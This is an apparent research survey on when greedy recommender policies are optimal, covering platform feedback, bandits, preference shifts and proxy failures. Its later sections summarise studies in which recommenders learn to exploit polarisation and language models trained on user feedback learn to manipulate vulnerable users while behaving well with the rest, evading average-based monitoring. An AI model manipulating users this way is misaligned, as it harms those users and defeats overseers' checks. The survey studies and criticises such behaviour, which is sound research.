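At $\epsilon=0$, each viewer group always gets the provider group with the highest base utility, and at $\epsilon=1$, every viewer group sees all $L$ provider groups equally often. According to the theorem, the platform settles at a lower welfare as $\epsilon$ rises and more random recommendations are mixed in.

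The theorem's "greedy" policy ranks provider groups by base utility $b_{k,l}$, while an ordinary greedy policy ranks them by current utility, which includes the population effect. The two rankings can differ when one provider group is much larger than another.

### One group of viewers

If there is only one viewer group, the formula in the proof gives a stronger result than the theorem states. Let $\lambda$ be the number of viewers and $\pi_l$ the share of recommendations that go to provider group $l$. That group gets exposure $\pi_l\lambda$ and settles at $a_2\pi_l\lambda$ providers, so viewers' satisfaction is

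$$s=\sum_l\pi_l b_l+a_0a_2\lambda\sum_l\pi_l^2 .$$

In equilibrium $\lambda=a_1s$. Solving for $\lambda$ and multiplying by $s$ gives the welfare

$$R=a_1\left(\frac{\sum_l\pi_l b_l}{1-\kappa\sum_l\pi_l^2}\right)^2,\qquad \kappa=a_0a_1a_2 .$$

The number $\kappa$ measures the strength of the feedback between the two sides. It has to be below 1, or the populations could grow without limit.

The numerator is largest when all recommendations go to the provider group with the highest base utility. The denominator is smallest when all recommendations go to a single group, no matter which. The greedy policy on base utility does both, so no other fixed policy can do better.

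With base utilities of 1 and 0.9, $\kappa=0.3$ and $a_1=1$, sending everyone to the better provider group yields $(1/0.7)^2=2.04$. Sending everyone to the worse group yields 1.65, and an even split yields 1.25, so in this case concentrating the audience matters more than picking the better group.

An ordinary greedy policy can get stuck at 1.65. If $a_0=0.3$ and the worse group starts with over a third of a unit more providers than the better one, the worse group has higher current utility, so the policy sends it all the viewers. It settles at about 1.29 providers and a utility of 1.29, while the neglected group shrinks to zero providers and offers a utility of only 1. Kiyohara, interviewed about the team's work, describes the default approach as greedy on current utility and says it is guaranteed to be optimal in the long run when effects are linear and homogeneous. The theorem supports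 this only if current and base utility produce the same ranking.

### Several groups of viewers

With more than one viewer group, the proof shows only that welfare lies between two bounds that both fall as $\epsilon$ increases. Welfare itself could still rise, unless the population effects are so weak that the bounds nearly coincide.

Random recommendation can yield more welfare than the greedy policy. Take three viewer groups, two provider groups and $\kappa=0.45$, with $a_1=1$. Two of the viewer groups get a base utility of 0.01 from provider group A and nothing from B, and the third gets 0.9 from A and 1 from B. Recommending greedily on base utility then yields welfare of 3.33, and recommending at random yields 3.50. The bounds are far too wide to rule this out, at 1.0 and 100 for the greedy policy and 0.9 and 8.5 for the random one. The example depends on strong feedback: with $\kappa=0.33$,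 the greedy policy yields 2.23 and the random one 1.80.

A more important limitation is that the theorem compares the greedy policy only with mixtures towards random recommendation. It doesn't cover policies that concentrate attention *more* than the greedy one does. The proof's formula can be used to check such a policy. It amounts to solving one equation per viewer group:

$$\lambda_k=a_1\sum_l\pi_{k,l}b_{k,l}+\kappa\sum_{k'}\Big(\sum_l\pi_{k,l}\pi_{k',l}\Big)\lambda_{k'},\qquad R=\frac{1}{a_1}\sum_k\lambda_k^2 .$$

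The term in brackets is the overlap between what groups $k$ and $k'$ see. A viewer group benefits from another group's size to the extent that both watch the same providers.

Suppose there are two viewer groups and two provider groups. Each viewer group has a different favourite provider group, which gives it a base utility of 1, while the other gives it 0.9. The slope of the population effect is 0.3, the other slopes are 1, and there are no constant terms. Kiyohara and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their formula gives the following equilibria.

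| Policy | Viewers in each group | Providers in each group | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each viewer group gets its favourite | 1.43 and 1.43 | 1.43 and 1.43 | 4.08 |
| Random | 1.36 and 1.36 | 1.36 and 1.36 | 3.68 |
| Everyone gets the same provider group | 2.43 and 2.33 | 4.75 and 0 | 11.29 |

Under greedy matching, the two viewer groups have no overlap, so each satisfies $\lambda=1+0.3\lambda$. If everyone gets the same provider group, the overlap is complete and the total number of viewers $S$ satisfies $S=1.9+0.6S$, which gives $S=4.75$. The viewers who give up their favourite lose 0.1 in base utility, but the population effect rises from 0.43 to 1.43, so even these viewers' satisfaction increases, from 1.43 to 2.33.

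Mixing towards random recommendation cannot produce this gain. It increases each viewer group's overlap with the other group but reduces its overlap with itself. Each provider group still gets half the total attention, and the only change is that viewers see more of what they like less. Welfare therefore falls from 4.08 to 3.68, as the theorem predicts, but the comparison leaves out a much better policy.

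The exact figure of 11.29 is not very reliable because it comes from a linear model, in which more providers always improve the content at the same rate. With a slope of 0.5, the pooled platform in this model would grow forever. When feedback is weaker, with a slope below about 0.047, greedy matching has higher welfare than pooling.

### The starting point can decide the outcome

An ordinary greedy policy can reach either 4.08 or 11.29 in this example, depending on the initial populations. Each viewer group gets 0.1 more base utility from its favourite provider group, and each unit of difference in provider populations adds 0.3 in favour of the larger group. The policy therefore stops recommending the smaller provider group once the difference exceeds 1/3.

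Suppose each viewer group starts at size 1. If the provider groups start at 1.2 and 1, the difference is too small to change any viewer's favourite. That difference shrinks over time, and welfare settles at 4.08. If the provider groups start at 1.5 and 1, all viewers go to the larger group. The other group gets no exposure and disappears, and welfare rises to 11.29.

The greedy policy does better here on the platform that starts out less balanced, but only by luck, because it doesn't compare the two equilibria. With one viewer group, the same mechanism led it to the worse equilibrium.

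### Unequal effects and crossover

The proof also works only if the population effect is equally strong for all provider groups. Suppose there is one viewer group, provider group A always has a utility of 1, group B has a utility of 0.8 plus 0.5 times its population, and the other slopes are 1.

If B starts with a population below 0.4, its utility is below 1 and the greedy policy shows only A. B then shrinks to zero, and the platform settles at one unit of viewers with a satisfaction of 1, so welfare is 1. If the platform showed only B instead, viewers and providers would both settle at $0.8/(1-0.5)=1.6$, and welfare would be $1.6^2=2.56$.

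Kiyohara and colleagues call this pattern *crossover*. The group with the lower utility today would overtake the other if it grew, but the greedy policy keeps it from growing. If populations adjust fully in each period, showing B for one period is enough to change this. Doing so gives up 0.2 in welfare and raises B's population from 0 to 1, and the greedy policy picks B from then on.

Kiyohara and colleagues use a similar example to prove their Proposition 3, which states that the greedy policy can be suboptimal under unequal effects even if all responses are linear. They give A a base utility of 1 and no population effect, and B a base utility of 0.9 and a feedback strength of 0.4. If $y$ is the share of recommendations that go to B, welfare is proportional to

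$$\left(\frac{1-0.1y}{1-0.4y^2}\right)^2 .$$

This equals 1 under the greedy policy, where $y=0$, and 2.25 if all recommendations go to B, but it is below 1 when B's share is between 0 and 25%. A platform that diverted 10% of its recommendations to B and waited for the populations to settle would see welfare fall by about 1%, and might conclude that the greedy policy was right. The loss from diverting viewers grows in proportion to $y$, while the benefit grows with $y^2$, because B needs an audience to improve and viewers benefit from the improvement only when they see B.

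The greedy policy can stay optimal even when population effects are unequal. If the provider group with the higher base utility also has the stronger population effect, greedy on base utility is still optimal for a single viewer group, by the same argument about the numerator and denominator. For B to be the better choice, the utility curves must cross at a provider population that the audience can support. If B's slope were 0.15 instead of 0.5, B would need 1.33 units of providers to overtake A, but the whole audience would support only 0.94. B can be the better choice only if its slope is above 0.2.

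### Options that improve with use

In *rising bandits*, where the reward from an option can increase but never decrease, the best policy depends on why options improve. If they improve because time passes, the greedy policy is optimal when rewards are known, since no choice affects later rewards. If an option improves only when the system chooses it, the best policy is to pick the option with the highest total reward over the whole period and stay with it (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022, *Stochastic Rising Bandits*).

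Whether the greedy policy is optimal therefore depends on the length of the period. Say clip A always gets 3 minutes of watch time per play, while series B gets 2 minutes at first and 0.01 more with every further play, as its makers gain experience. B's average exceeds 3 minutes only if it is played more than 201 times. The greedy policy, which always shows A, is optimal if the platform expects fewer than 201 plays in total. If it expects more than 201, it should show B from the start.

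The problem is harder when the platform doesn't know how much B will improve. Metelli and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret proportional to the number of plays on at least one such problem, even with two options and no noise. B may improve suddenly after a long period without progress, or never improve, and the early data look the same in both cases.

Learning is easier if improvements get smaller over time, because no future improvement can then be larger than the latest one. If B is at 2.5 minutes, its last play added 0.001 and 300 plays remain, B cannot get past 2.8 minutes, so the platform can safely stay with A.

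The rule of staying with one option fails when choosing one option also improves others, as when a popular football clip encourages people to make other football clips. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) proves that the best policy is then NP-hard to find in general and need not be greedy or fixed. If the options fall into separate clusters, and choosing any option improves its whole cluster, the best policy picks one cluster and is greedy within it. These models have no viewer population, and neglected options do not decline, so they describe only part of what happens on a platform.

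### Saturation

The linear model favours concentration because each additional provider adds as much value as the last. In practice, adding 90 cooking creators to ten probably improves the best available clip more than adding 90 to 1,000. Peitz (2025) notes in *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly* that most theoretical work assumes linear network effects because they are easier to analyse, while empirical studies widely use logarithmic ones, in which each additional user counts for less. This is a reason to treat results that depend on linearity with some suspicion.

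*Saturation* means that the population effect flattens out once a provider group is large enough. It can reverse the ranking of policies. If the population effect in the example with two viewer groups stops growing at 0.3, which a provider group reaches with one unit of providers, greedy matching gives every viewer 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, for a welfare of 3.38. Pooling gives one viewer group 1.3 and the other 1.2, for a welfare of 3.13, because the last 1.5 of the pooled provider group's 2.5 units do not increase the population effect.

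If the platform started pooled, an ordinary greedy policy would still keep it that way. The second viewer group gets a utility of 1.2 from the large provider group but only 1 from its natural favourite, which has no providers left. The favourite would need two thirds of a unit of providers before switching became worthwhile at current utilities. The policy therefore misses the better equilibrium by concentrating attention too much, whereas in the linear version it could do so by concentrating attention too little.

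If all viewers have the same tastes, saturation doesn't make it better to spread attention across provider groups. Moving the whole audience from any mixture of groups to the group with the highest utility raises satisfaction immediately, and the extra exposure can only improve that group further. Spreading attention helps only when different viewers need different providers, as in the earlier example of sports fans and cooks.

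Neither crossover nor saturation proves that the greedy policy will fail. Kiyohara points out both in curves fitted to KuaiRec, a data set from a video app, but presents the simulation based on those curves as a case where the greedy policy can be optimal in the long run.

### More concentration or less

In two economic models from 2026, the best correction depends on how creators respond to attention. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) assume that creators put in more effort when they expect a larger audience, which improves the content for everyone who watches it. The best algorithm therefore shows some viewers content that is worth less to them than their time. It gives no attention to creators below a certain ability and a substantial amount to those just above it. Creators of medium ability get extra viewers from their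 own category, and the most able may also get viewers from other categories.

This supports the case for more concentration, but different people lose out than in the pooling example, where both viewer groups ended up better off. In Chen and colleagues' model, the creator's regular audience benefits, while viewers from another category get nothing from the content. The platform maximises advertising revenue, but if it knows everyone's tastes and abilities, its choice of content also maximises viewers' total surplus.

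Wang, Feng and Wan (2026), in *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platforms*, study a platform that earns money from advertising and from creators' followers. In the simpler version of the model, a creator gains followers more slowly as their number approaches a maximum. The value of sending one more viewer to creator $i$ is

$$\Psi_i=\rho_i\Big[1+\frac{r}{\delta}\,p\,\rho_i\Big(1-\frac{S_i}{m_i}\Big)\Big].$$

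Here $\rho_i$ is the creator's ability to turn traffic into revenue, $S_i$ is the current number of followers and $m_i$ is the maximum. Revenue per follower is proportional to $r$, $\delta$ is the discount rate and $p$ is the rate at which viewers become followers. The 1 in the brackets stands for immediate advertising revenue, and the rest is the future value of new followers.

One of the paper's examples has two creators with abilities 2 and 1.5 and maximums of 10 and 15, with $r=2$ and $p=\delta=1$. The greedy policy always sends all traffic to the more able creator, because each view earns 2 instead of 1.5. If both creators start with no followers, the best policy also does this until the more able creator has 5 followers. That creator's $\Psi$ has then fallen from 10 to 6, the same as the other creator's, so the platform starts to split its traffic. The less able creator eventually reaches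 about 13.3 followers.

With saturation, the best policy here spreads traffic more widely but not equally, and a creator with an ability below about 0.78 would still get none. But Wang and colleagues find that if followers recruit other followers by word of mouth, the platform may do best to send all its traffic to a lagging creator for a while, even if that creator has the lower $\Psi$ at the time, because early growth speeds up later growth. Their objective is revenue, so these results do not show what would be best for viewers.

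### A checklist for the greedy policy

In the model of Kiyohara and colleagues, any one of the following conditions is enough for an ordinary greedy policy to be optimal in the long run:

- **The number of providers does not affect utility.** The greedy policy then gives each viewer group the highest possible satisfaction, which also makes the group as large as it can be. This extends the proof for fixed populations to platforms whose viewers come and go.
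- **All viewers have the same tastes, and the leading provider group deserves its lead.** It must stay ahead as the populations adjust, and no other group may be able to do better with the whole audience. Equal linear effects meet this condition if the group with the highest base utility also has the highest current utility at the start and keeps it.
- **Every viewer group's favourite is already saturated.** It must stay saturated with only the viewers who prefer it, and no other provider group may be able to offer those viewers more at full size.

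Equal linear effects alone do not guarantee that the greedy policy is optimal, because greedy matching can do much worse than pooling when there are several viewer groups. If none of the listed conditions holds, the greedy policy may still be optimal, but the platform has to compare equilibria to find out.

When the greedy policy fails, the remedy depends on the cause. If viewers have similar tastes and content keeps improving with scale, the platform should concentrate attention more. If tastes differ and a modest audience is enough for good content, it should spread attention more widely. If there is crossover and only one viewer group, it should concentrate attention as much as before, but on a different provider group.

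## Theory for users whose preferences shift with what they see

The models of growing platforms let groups of viewers grow and shrink but assume that each viewer's tastes stay the same. Recommendations may also change tastes. Someone who sees enough good match highlights may start to follow football, and someone who hears the same song every day may get tired of it. A policy that looks ahead can account for such changes, sometimes to the user's benefit. It can also increase its reward by changing users in ways they would not want, which is the main argument for keeping recommenders greedy.

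### Recommendations that win converts

Some models assume that a liked recommendation brings in more users who like the same thing. *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2018) studies this effect on a platform that cannot tell what type of user has arrived. *Contextual Bandits Evolving Over Finite Time* (Deshpande, Jain and Moharir, 2019) studies it on a platform that sees the user's type before it makes a recommendation.

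An urn shows how this works. It starts with one sports ball and one cooking ball. At each step, the app draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the ball's label is the type of the next viewer. The app then plays a clip. If the viewer finishes it, the app adds a ball with that clip's label. Sports fans finish sports clips with probability 0.8 and cooking clips with probability 0.4, while cooks finish cooking clips with probability 0.7 and sports clips with probability 0.2. (Deshpande and colleagues use these probabilities in one of their simulations.)

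| Chance that the viewer finishes | Greedy: each viewer's favourite | Sports for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| First clip | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Second clip | 0.751 | 0.550 |
| Third clip | 0.751 | 0.590 |

In the last column, the first viewer is equally likely to be a fan or a cook, so the chance of finishing is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the viewer finishes, the urn holds two sports balls and one cooking ball, and the next chance is 0.6. Otherwise it stays at 0.5, so the average for the second clip is 0.55.

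After three clips, the greedy policy has 2.25 finished clips to the other policy's 1.64. But under the other policy nobody ever adds a cooking ball, so almost all viewers are eventually sports fans and the chance of finishing approaches 0.8. The other policy's total overtakes the greedy policy's after about 70 clips. The greedy policy also drifts towards sports, because sports fans finish sports clips slightly more often than cooking fans finish cooking clips, but the drift is very slow.

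Deshpande and colleagues likewise conclude, without proof, that over an infinite horizon the platform should show everybody the item with the highest success probability of all. In their model, influence fades with time, so a liked recommendation at step $t$ adds $\delta/\sqrt{t}$ to the share of matching users, before the shares are rescaled to sum to 1. With their $\delta$ of 0.01, the addition falls from 0.01 at the first step to 0.0002 at step 2,500. In their simulations of 5,000 steps, giving all users the same item led to higher regret over short periods than matching them with their favourites. Even over a long period, the last recommendation should be greedy, since no recommendations follow it.

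Learning is harder if the app cannot see who has arrived. In Shah and colleagues' model, a user who doesn't prefer the recommended item yields no reward. If the best item is first shown to users who don't prefer it, its estimated reward falls and it attracts no new users who would like it. They proved that UCB, a simpler relative of LinUCB, may never get a reward from the best item, so its regret grows in proportion to time. To keep the audience balanced during learning, they always show the item with the least total reward so far, and commit to one item only afterwards.

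The urn records only the mix of viewers. The share of cooks could fall because cooks became sports fans, or because sports fans arrived and cooks left. Both cases give the same number of finished clips but affect the cooks very differently.

### Steering tastes on purpose

*Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) changes the platform's goal to maximising the share of one type of user, say sports fans, whether or not people like what they see. Each recommendation adds a ball to the urn, of the clip's type if the viewer likes it and of the other type if not.

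In one of the paper's examples, fans like sports clips with probability 0.7 and cooking clips with probability 0.1, while cooks like cooking clips with probability 0.5 and sports clips with probability 0.3. The urn again starts with one ball of each type. If everyone gets their favourite, the new ball is a sports ball with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the expected share of sports balls rises to 1.6/3, or 53%. If everyone gets cooking, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, because nearly all fans dislike the clip, and the expected share rises to 57%. The two shares are 55% and 61% after a second step, and approach 62.5% and 83% in the long run.

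Showing everybody cooking clips is thus the best way to produce sports fans here, but viewers eventually like only 17% of what they see, compared with 62.5% under the greedy policy.

Let $b_{ij}$ be the probability that type $i$ likes item $j$, and suppose the objective is to maximise the share of type 1 users. The optimal rule shows type 1 users their favourite item only if $b_{11}+b_{12}>1$, and type 2 users theirs only if $b_{21}+b_{22}<1$. Nadkarni and colleagues derived this rule by maximising the increase in that share in a single step, then proved that it also maximises the long-run share. It is also optimal for any finite period, because it does not depend on the current mix of types and a larger share now means a larger expected share later. Shortening the horizon therefore does not protect users from a system whose objective is to change their tastes.

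The result depends on the strong assumption that disliking one thing makes people prefer the other. The result also leaves out the damage to the platform, which Nadkarni and colleagues consider only in an extension with two competing recommenders.

### Satiation

Some changes in taste are temporary. Psychologists use the term *satiation* for the loss of enjoyment that comes with repetition. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, gave each item $k$ a satiation level $s_{k,t}$ that rises when the user sees the item and then decays. Without random noise, the model is

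$$s_{k,t}=\gamma_k\,(s_{k,t-1}+u_{k,t-1}),\qquad \text{reward}=b_k-\lambda_k s_{k,t}.$$

Here $u_{k,t-1}$ is 1 if the system showed the item in the previous step and 0 otherwise, and $b_k$ is the item's reward when fresh. The parameter $\gamma_k$ is the fraction of satiation that remains after one step, and $\lambda_k$ sets how strongly satiation lowers the reward.

Suppose a viewer watches a fresh comedy clip for 3.75 minutes and a fresh news clip for 3 minutes, with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$ for both. The app has three clips to play.

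| Clip | Greedy | Resting comedy once |
|---|---|---|
| First | Comedy: 3.75 | Comedy: 3.75 |
| Second | Comedy: 3.25 | News: 3.00 |
| Third | Comedy: 3.00 | Comedy: 3.50 |
| Total minutes | 10.00 | 10.25 |

After one comedy clip, satiation is 0.5, so a second is worth 3.25 minutes, more than the news. Playing it raises satiation to 0.5 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75. If the app plays the news instead, satiation falls to 0.25. The greedy policy repeats comedy too soon because it counts the gain of 0.25 minutes on the second clip but not the loss of 0.5 minutes on the third.

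Leqi and colleagues proved that the greedy policy is optimal when satiation has no random component and all items share the same values of $b$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. In that case, it rotates through the items, which produces variety without planning. When items differ, finding the best sequence gets much harder as its length grows, so they suggest planning a limited number of steps at a time. With the parameters above, their bound implies that planning ten clips at a time loses at most 20 minutes over 100 clips, or 0.2 minutes per clip.

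Here planning helps the viewer, and there is nothing to gain from changing the viewer's underlying taste, since $b$ is fixed.

### Why a long horizon can reward manipulation

The case against long horizons starts with systems that can change users' tastes more permanently. A system rewarded for future engagement can increase it by finding better recommendations or by making users easier to please or predict.

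Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process with a variable $\theta$ for the user's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Actions can change $\theta$, and $\theta$ determines how the user evaluates what happens. A recommender that adds up clicks over $H$ steps then maximises

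$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

which judges every recommendation by the preferences the user has at that moment.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one, for a reward of −100, but it makes him a believer who values each later one at +100. Over $H$ steps, the total is $-100+100(H-1)$. If leaving him alone earns nothing, converting him yields a higher total reward when $H$ exceeds 2. They also proved a more general result for users with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the average long-run reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, changing the user is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon.

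A learning algorithm can discover such a strategy by trial and error. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained one on five simulated users, each of whom received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. An article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later. With left-wing users, the algorithm first used some recommendations to infer their views. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and later got more clicks on left-wing articles because their preference for these had grown stronger. It exploited polarisation with every user except the centrist.

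Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits *user tampering* if its policy differs from the one it would have learned in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. This test is useful in a simulation but hard to apply to a real platform, because nobody can observe that other world. The experiment also assumed polarisation, so it shows that an algorithm can find a way to increase its reward by changing users if one exists, not that real feeds polarise people this way.

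### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour, such as a different mix of users or different interests among the same users. An incentive to cause the shift is *present* if doing so would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the algorithm would learn to do so with enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. An algorithm *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. The paper found that removing the incentive is harder than rewarding the system only for the next click, because a short horizon hides the incentive but leaves it present.

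One of their tests is a repeated choice between "defect" and "cooperate". Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. A greedy algorithm should therefore always defect and average −0.5 per step, even though always cooperating would average 0. Cooperation is a bad sign in this test because it means later effects have influenced a system designed to ignore them.

Simple greedy algorithms passed the test, but many failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. No learner optimised for future rewards, but the selection favoured those whose earlier actions had left them in a good position. Even without population-based training, Q-learning, a standard method, mostly cooperated in three of five runs when set to ignore future rewards. Its current action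 tended to match its previous one, so cooperation appeared to bring a higher immediate reward.

The same outer loop had a similar effect in a toy news recommender whose users' interests and loyalty depended on what they saw. Click predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

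A company could create an outer loop without noticing. If it trains several greedy models and keeps the one with the most engagement after a month, it selects over a one-month horizon and can favour a model that happens to make users easier to please.

### Greedy policies change users too

The usual objection to short horizons is that a greedy policy also shifts preferences, even though it isn't designed to. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared greedy and long-horizon policies in a simulation. Users gradually adopted preferences from which they expected more engagement, and some preferences made their choices more predictable. The table gives total engagement for four policies, judged by three sets of preferences.

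| Preferences used to judge engagement | Greedy | Long-horizon | Greedy with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy got 31% more engagement than the greedy one, but its recommendations had negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The greedy policy shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less far. Its recommendations were only about a third as valuable by users' initial preferences as by their preferences at the time.

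Users therefore gain only a little protection when a recommender does not aim to change their preferences. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer having no incentive to change them, since people should be free to change their minds for good reasons.

A short horizon can even make matters worse. Carroll et al. (2024) distinguish three effects of shortening it. Some kinds of influence take several steps, so a system trained on shorter periods cannot learn them. Others no longer earn enough reward within the period to be worthwhile, as with Bob. But a short horizon also leaves out later losses. Clickbait gets the next click but loses the user's trust, so a greedy system shows it, while a system with a longer horizon would learn to avoid it. According to the paper, this was one of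 YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. No single choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

Short horizons also give up the benefits of planning, such as resting a comedy series. *MONA* (2025), a paper on training AI agents in general, proposes a compromise. The agent still maximises only an immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects:

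$$r=r^{I}+r^{A}.$$

Here $r^I$ is the ordinary immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer then supplies the foresight, and the agent has no reason to learn a long strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. In a recommender, for example, the overseer could be an editor who rewards variety. The approval must not come from a model that predicts next month's watch time, because that would bring back the original incentive. The agent can still exploit errors in the single-step reward.

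Such errors can be enough to cause manipulation. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were vulnerable to it, even when only 2% of users were, and behaved appropriately with the rest. A platform that monitors only the average change in its users could easily miss this.

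### Penalising the change

Another approach is to put the change itself into the objective. The penalised policies in the table maximise a weighted sum of three measures of expected engagement:

$$E_{\text{now}}+w_1E_{\text{initial}}+w_2E_{\text{random}}.$$

The first term is engagement under the user's current preferences. The second is the value of the same items under the user's initial preferences, and the third is their value under the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues use these last preferences to approximate "natural" change, and they weight the three terms equally.

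The penalised long-horizon policy has the highest sum, as expected, because it was trained to maximise that sum. But the penalty cut the long-horizon policy's engagement by 30%, to below that of the plain greedy policy, so a platform paid by engagement would have little reason to adopt it. The greedy policy, by contrast, got more engagement with a penalty than without one.

A real platform cannot observe preferences directly, so the 2022 paper also trained a model to infer them from past choices. A policy trained on this model still scored 15.52 when evaluated against the simulated users' true preferences, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. But the method requires an assumption about how preferences determine choices, and real users may be much more complicated. Random recommendations are also a debatable baseline, since a random feed influences people too.

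*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap instead of a penalty. It measures the distance between a user's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy, and limits both the total over a period and the shift in any single step. Bob's sudden conversion would probably break the single-step limit. The cap applies to good and bad influence alike, so it would also restrict a language course that quickly made someone fond of French films.

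Users can partly protect their opinions from drift by ignoring some recommendations. In the model from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users who always click drift the most. Those who steadily click less return to their original opinions but eventually get nothing from the platform, while those who adjust their clicking to the drift end up in between. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds a similar trade-off on social networks, where limiting the drift means consuming less content. Both models require users to notice that their opinions are changing.

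Preference shifts are hard to measure because people's behaviour can change when their preferences haven't. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studied a temporary campaign that promoted one category of content and had a lasting effect on users' feeds. It attributes this to the recommender, which had rarely shown the category before and learned from the campaign that some users liked it. Someone who looked only at clicks could have mistaken this for a change in preferences. The distinction matters in practice because Pinterest already uses rewards for longer-term engagement, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026).

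### Whose preferences count?

Even perfect measurements would not settle which preferences to use when judging a user's welfare. Suppose the app in the first urn example turns a cook into a sports fan. The cook used to finish 70% of cooking clips and would have finished only 20% of sports clips, but now finishes 80% of sports clips. The change is a small gain by the new preferences and a large loss by the old ones.

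Counting only the old preferences would protect Bob if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the best policy keeps him one, and draws him back if he later has doubts. Counting only the old preferences can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that counts only his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

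Counting only the final preferences is worse in Bob's case, because it ignores his initial objection and makes conversion worthwhile even with a horizon of one step. But the same mathematics could describe a student who dislikes a difficult subject and comes to love it, and many people would favor the student's later preferences. We therefore need more than the mathematics to decide which preferences should count.

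Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find serious problems with all of them. The most cautious allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user could come to have. This rules out Bob's conversion, but it can also rule out everything except doing nothing. They suggest that designers must either accept such caution or judge which kinds of influence are legitimate.

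*Recommended Selves* (2026) bases that judgement on second-order desires (what people want to want). Influence is objectionable if users could not endorse it on reflection. This explains why someone might resent a feed they click on all evening, and clicks alone cannot reveal that resentment. But Bob may endorse his conversion once it is complete, so a platform using this test would still have to decide whether to ask him before or after.

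## Theory for rewards that measure welfare badly

A system can optimise the wrong quantity even if users' preferences never change and everyone agrees on what is good for them. When it does, planning further ahead sometimes makes users better off and sometimes worse off.

### A wrong horizon and a wrong reward

Suppose an app shows a user the same item, either A or B, on every visit. Item A keeps the user for 10 minutes per visit and gives them a welfare of 2, while item B keeps them for 6 minutes and gives them a welfare of 5. If the user returns with probability $r$ after each visit, they make $1/(1-r)$ visits on average.

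| Case | Item | Return probability | Total minutes | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users return more after A | A | 0.9 | 100 | 20 |
| | B | 0.8 | 30 | 25 |
| Users return more after B | A | 0.8 | 50 | 10 |
| | B | 0.9 | 60 | 50 |

B is better for users in both cases, but a greedy app that counts minutes always shows A. In the first case, a longer horizon favours the worse item even more strongly, since A's lead grows from 10 against 6 minutes to 100 against 30. In the second case, the longer horizon corrects the choice. An app that counted welfare would choose B in both cases, with either horizon. The fault here is therefore the reward, and a longer horizon only sometimes makes up for it. (It can also give the system an incentive to change what users want, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.)

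Maximizing long-run minutes favors the item that is better for users only if retention tracks welfare strongly enough. Here, the app chooses B only if users are more than 10/6 ≈ 1.67 times as likely to leave after A as after B. With return probabilities of 0.85 for A and 0.9 for B, users return more often after B, the better item, but A still yields more long-run minutes, about 67 compared with 60.

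Optimising over too short a horizon is easily confused with optimising a poor measure of welfare. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) criticise chatbot training that relies on users' immediate satisfaction, and call for "long-horizon alignment". That would require a better measure of well-being as well as a longer horizon.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

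Each of the four kinds of Goodhart failure that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish has a counterpart in recommendation.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. An app that picks the clip with the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose the true quality of clips has a standard deviation of 1 point, and a single viewer's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A new clip with 9 ratings averages 2 points above the mean for all clips, and an older clip with 81 ratings averages 1.5 points above it. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the best estimates of the clips' true quality are 1.0 and 1.35 points above the mean, so the app should show the older clip. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest kind of failure to correct, because Bayes' rule shows how.

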